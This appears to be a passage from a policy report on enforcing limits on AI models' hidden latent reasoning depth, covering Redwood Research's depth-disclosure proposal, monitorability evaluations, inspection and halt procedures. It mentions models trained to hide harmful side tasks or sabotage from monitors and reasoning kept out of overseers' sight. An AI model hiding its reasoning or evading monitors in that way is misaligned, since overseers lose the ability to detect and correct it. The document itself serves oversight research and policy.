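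It is hard to set the threshold by measuring existing models. Anyone can calculate the depth of an open model and test how well it can be monitored, but deeper open models also tend to be larger, so if a deeper model is harder to monitor, its size might be the reason. Closed models are more capable, but their depths are secret. Looped models come closest to isolating the effect of depth, because an operator can change the depth without changing the weights. Huginn's scores rose with extra loops, then levelled off at different depths for different tasks. This shows that depth can add ability, but scores on school science questions are weak evidence of how depth affects the ability to plan sabotage.

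In a better experiment, researchers would train several copies of a capable model that differed only in their number of loops, teach each one to hide a harmful task from a monitor, and find the depth at which the monitor began to fail. The result might still apply only to models of similar ability, since a more capable model may need fewer steps for the same plan. Officials would have to repeat the experiment as models improved, and might have to lower the limit even as the ordinary growth of models created pressure to raise it.

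For now, a depth limit of 17,000 would be based on precedent. Companies have released models up to about that depth, and people have been able to read at least some of their reasoning. This justifies looking closely at anything much deeper, but it doesn't show that a model at 16,000 is safe. The ban on proportional growth has a somewhat firmer basis because it doesn't depend on knowing how many steps a dangerous plan takes. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts can keep taking hidden steps as a plan gets longer, while a model with a fixed depth eventually runs out of them.

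## How could compliance be checked when architectures are secret?

The most capable models are closed, and their developers reveal little about how they are designed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog post about the Astra dispute, GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, but OpenAI never gave a figure for GPT-4. The post points out that outsiders would not know if Anthropic had just built an ordinary transformer with 180 layers. To apply a depth limit, officials therefore need facts that companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

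### What an inspector has to know

| Fact | Rules that depend on it | Where an inspector could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The computation graph, meaning which operations feed into which | Depth limits, bans on loops | Model code, or the engineers who wrote it |
| The highest loop count and the largest number of hidden steps | Depth limits, the ban on proportional growth | Deployment settings and usage logs, plus tests to find the highest useful number |
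| What the system stores, or passes between sessions and agents | Depth limits on whole systems | The software that runs the model |
| The training recipe, including added tokens and the path of backpropagation | Redwood Research's conditions for readable points, the ban on backpropagation | Training code and records |
| The raw chain of thought | Tests of legibility, paraphrasing and monitorability | Special access from the developer |
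| Answers without a chain of thought | No-CoT tests | Ordinary customer access, if users can switch the reasoning off |

Outsiders can usually get only the last of these. Researchers measured Astra's no-CoT ability within days of its release, but they could not tell from the scores how many loops the model ran. The speed of its answers would not reveal this either, because it also depends on the chips and on how many requests the company handles at once.

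Partial access to a model can mislead evaluators. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how often monitors caught agents doing a hidden side task. OpenAI supplied reasoning traces for some of its models, and access to GPT-5's traces raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, so the difference might be due to the model or to the summaries.

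Facts about architecture, settings, memory and training have to come from the company's code and records, or from people who work there. Code is stronger evidence than records or staff accounts, if it is the code the company actually runs. The weights alone are not enough, because a full-bandwidth transformer has the same weights whether its hidden feedback is on or off.

Training is the hardest part to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* mostly avoids indicators of how a developer trained a model, such as how much pressure training put on the chain of thought. It avoids them because outsiders often can't verify them and because they expose commercially sensitive details. Redwood's conditions are less demanding because they depend on a few questions with fairly definite answers, which an engineer on the project would know. One is whether the developer added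 new tokens, and another is whether it backpropagated through the old ones.

### Redwood Research's proposal

Redwood Research published its transparency proposal on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Under the proposal, companies would work with outside evaluators to produce verified reports on the rough spread of opaque serial depth across all their near-frontier models. Ideally, each report would give the greatest depth of any such model in more than trivial use, and the depth of the models staff use most. It would express these figures as multiples of an open model's depth, calculated the same way.

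Because depth can miss some hidden communication, Redwood would also like companies to disclose whether their agents exchange vectors, share memories stored as vectors, or read parts of each other's KV caches.

Evaluators would not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. An evaluator might ask several engineers separately whether anything except tokens passes from the top of the model back to the bottom, and whether operators can change the loop count. Anyone who knew the company's figure was wrong could then contact the evaluator privately.

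Interviews with engineers are better at revealing large differences in depth than small ones. Suppose a company's main product is the 60-layer reference model, and it also has a version with two loops and a version that uses 1,000 continuous thoughts. Their depths are about 1.0, 1.9 and 970 times that of Gemma 3 27B. An engineer who knew the design would not confuse the last figure with the others, so honest interviews could expose it even if nobody remembered the details. Interviews would be much less useful for telling 1.9 from 2.1, which would matter if the limit were twice the depth of Gemma 3 27B. Testimony is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on proportional growth than to enforcing a numerical limit close to the depth of ordinary models.

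Interviews also fail if the people who know the answer lie, or if no one person knows enough. The team that sets the loop count may not know how another team stores the cache. An anonymous source made Astra's reported design public through The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, but not the details needed to calculate its depth. An official reporting channel would let such a source give those details to someone who could check them.

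### Why the reports would include prototypes

Redwood defines near-frontier models as all general-purpose models inside a company that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes the company never plans to release. Redwood includes them because public understanding of monitorability has to keep up with research on new architectures. Abandoning a design also costs less early on. If reports covered only released models, outsiders would first hear of a new design after the developer had paid for the full training run.

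Depth reports would still have gaps. If a company tested continuous thoughts in small models and then scaled them up in one large step, they would not appear in any report until the large model existed. A capable prototype that only a few researchers ran might also be left out, because the greatest depth in the report is based only on "non-trivial" use.

Another part of the proposal would partly close these gaps. Each company would publish a policy explaining how it identifies architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning, what evidence would show that such an architecture does not reduce monitorability, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Companies would also disclose roughly how much they invest in these architectures, for example as a share of research computing power and a number of researchers. Outsiders would then have warning of a sharp rise in that share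 before any large model existed.

Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and possibly whenever a new method produces a much deeper near-frontier model. Outside experts would see the full results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings. They could remove trade secrets from the published version.

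METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a partial precedent. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. An outside reviewer with confidential access can therefore publicly disagree with the company that provided it. However, the review tested an argument about risk, which is a different task from checking a secret architecture.

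### What developers already disclose

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, a workshop paper, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed that developers let outside parties read the raw chain of thought and report four indicators:

- **Naturalness:** whether people can follow the text.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
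- **Detection:** how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

A November update, written after the Astra dispute, counts outside access as a separate, fifth indicator. It also expands that access to include architecture specifications, because the presence of a chain of thought no longer shows that the model needs it. A looped model can keep writing one while depending on it less.

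The paper turns some of the indicators into fairly specific measurements. For naturalness, a language model calibrated against human ratings scores each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). For faithfulness, the paper recommends several tests, since a paraphrase test might expose a hidden code but miss a justification that the model generated after reaching its answer. It otherwise lets developers choose the tests, so they can use better methods as these appear, but this makes companies hard to compare.

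The updated audit covers disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. All three companies fully disclosed uplift and partly disclosed the other four indicators. The paper argues that full reporting is feasible because at least one company has reported every indicator. That seems too generous, since partial disclosure can mean that a company covered one subject area or published summaries instead of raw data. The audit shows that full reporting is feasible for uplift, but it doesn't show this for the other indicators.

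Even with complete disclosure of these indicators, officials could not work out a depth figure. They would also need the architecture specifications, which the paper proposes sharing only with qualified outsiders.

### Trade secrets and cost

Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy. According to *Transparency Disclosures*, Anthropic said in October that it would generally seek to give outside evaluators architectural details that were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that "information about architectures presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Raw reasoning is also sensitive because rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

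Redwood accepts that its reports would reveal some intellectual property, but considers the public interest more important. A depth multiple reveals little about the design, because a figure of 1.9 could mean two loops through 60 layers or one pass through about 120. But rivals would learn from a much larger figure that the company was trying something new, and they might copy it.

*What is neuralese?* reports that after the news about Astra, OpenAI employees raised the related worry that talking about the technique may help bring it about. The post replies that researchers at leading laboratories already know about neuralese, while legislators and the public need the information to respond. This argument is persuasive for a general warning, but less so for engineering details that could help a rival build the same model.

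Confidential inspection avoids most of the leaks. An inspector could run the Google DeepMind calculator on the company's own computers and leave with only the result, but would have to confirm that the company actually uses the code they tested.

Giving access only to qualified outsiders also addresses an objection from the Frontier Model Forum, which declined to recommend that developers publish internal chains of thought. The Forum wants developers to prioritize faithful reasoning, without outside pressure to tidy up the text for readers. Confidential evaluators would create less of that pressure than the public would.

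The effort required depends on what companies have to report. Calculating depth takes little effort. Redwood Research believes that existing consumer AI models can calculate a reasonably tight bound from its document and the details of an architecture. *Transparency Disclosures* also predicts low costs, because developers already publish system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Stress tests take more effort, since researchers may have to fine-tune each model to hide its reasoning. Redwood also describes auditing games, in which investigators try to explain misbehaviour that researchers have built into a model, but says these need much more work and depend on the resources available.

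### How companies and governments have responded

No company seems to have adopted Redwood's depth reports. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied it was moving towards neuralese, and that Pachocki called preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a central goal of the company's research. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence if it took the technique further. Regular reports would show such an increase, which a single statement about present depth cannot do.

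Some OpenAI employees also argued that chain-of-thought monitoring was never a perfect or lasting solution, and that researchers should work on reading models' internal states directly. *What is neuralese?* agrees that monitoring has limits, but objects to giving up a working safeguard before its replacement exists.

Google DeepMind has been more open about monitorability than about architecture. *Transparency Disclosures* quotes the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which calls monitoring the model "more challenging compared to past models" but describes its reasoning as legible and informative. The company also says it may let outsiders see raw reasoning to put a limit on the model's hidden abilities, if the purpose justifies it.

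*Transparency Disclosures* summarises a proposal by Shah and Dragan that comes closer to a binding rule. They suggest preserving transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation, and requiring a developer that moves away from chain of thought to show that monitorability has not suffered. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a workable halt would probably have to do the same.

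In the United States, Senator Van Hollen questioned Altman about the claims surrounding Astra and called for a risk assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. According to the article, the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as planning to disempower humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill was still in committee.

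Federal policy currently relies more on cooperation. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that President Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. As of December 2026, no law seems to restrict latent reasoning by name, and no developer seems to have published a policy that would stop its own work on it.

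### What a halt would need beyond a report

Redwood's proposal is a transparency scheme, so a company could report that a prototype was 970 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B, pass every check on the accuracy of that figure, and continue training. Publicity might discourage the company, but *Transparency Disclosures* concludes from Astra's release that reputational pressure may not be enough.

A halt needs a regulator with the legal power to decide whether a company has complied. Evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation can report that it refused to answer, but a regulator must be able to read the code, question staff under penalty for lying, and order the work to stop. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would create a department that could inspect powerful models before release, withhold authorisation, and order dangerous systems modified or shut down, according to Tom's Guide. Such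 a department could use Redwood's interviews to decide where to look, then base its decision on the code, since a company would have good grounds to contest an order based only on an engineer's memory.

The procedure also needs deadlines. With reports every six months, a developer could begin training just after one report and be far into the run, or finished, before the next. It would have to file its design before each large run, and again before raising the loop count or adding an opaque memory. Officials would also need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and the law would have to say what happens if they miss it. Automatic approval would let everything through if the office were understaffed, while automatic refusal could stop the whole industry by accident. Refusal fits better with a burden of proof on the developer, but it would need a quick route for ordinary transformers.

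Mistakes like the one over DeepSeek-V4-Pro make an appeals process necessary. The appeal body would have to hear technical evidence in private and publish its reasons without the secret details. Training should stay paused during the appeal, or a developer could finish the run before the ruling. Idle computers are expensive, so the appeal would also need a short deadline.

Developers also have to know how to restart. Hubinger's proposal in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* would let them do so by improving monitoring or undoing the change. Under a depth limit, the developer would submit a shallower design. A company might comply by lowering a loop count in the settings, but a model trained to reason in continuous thoughts might need a new training run. Officials should therefore decide in advance whether extra fine-tuning could ever replace that run. The pause in the Sanders–Casar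 bill would instead end when the government finished its rules, so even a company with a safe design would have to wait.

After a restart, inspectors would have to check that the company kept to the approved design. They could record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever a file does, for the weights and the software that runs them. In unannounced checks, they could compare these fingerprints with the files on the company's servers. This would catch the company if it switched hidden feedback back on, as long as inspectors knew about all its servers.

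Reports would still be useful alongside a halt. The respondent to Hubinger also suggested that companies commit to disclosing how monitorable their internally used models are, with an outsider approving the methods and the unredacted results. These reports could include experiments, such as testing whether auditors notice a bad tendency that another team has trained into a model. Such tests are too easily disputed to justify stopping a company's work, but they could reveal problems that a depth limit misses.
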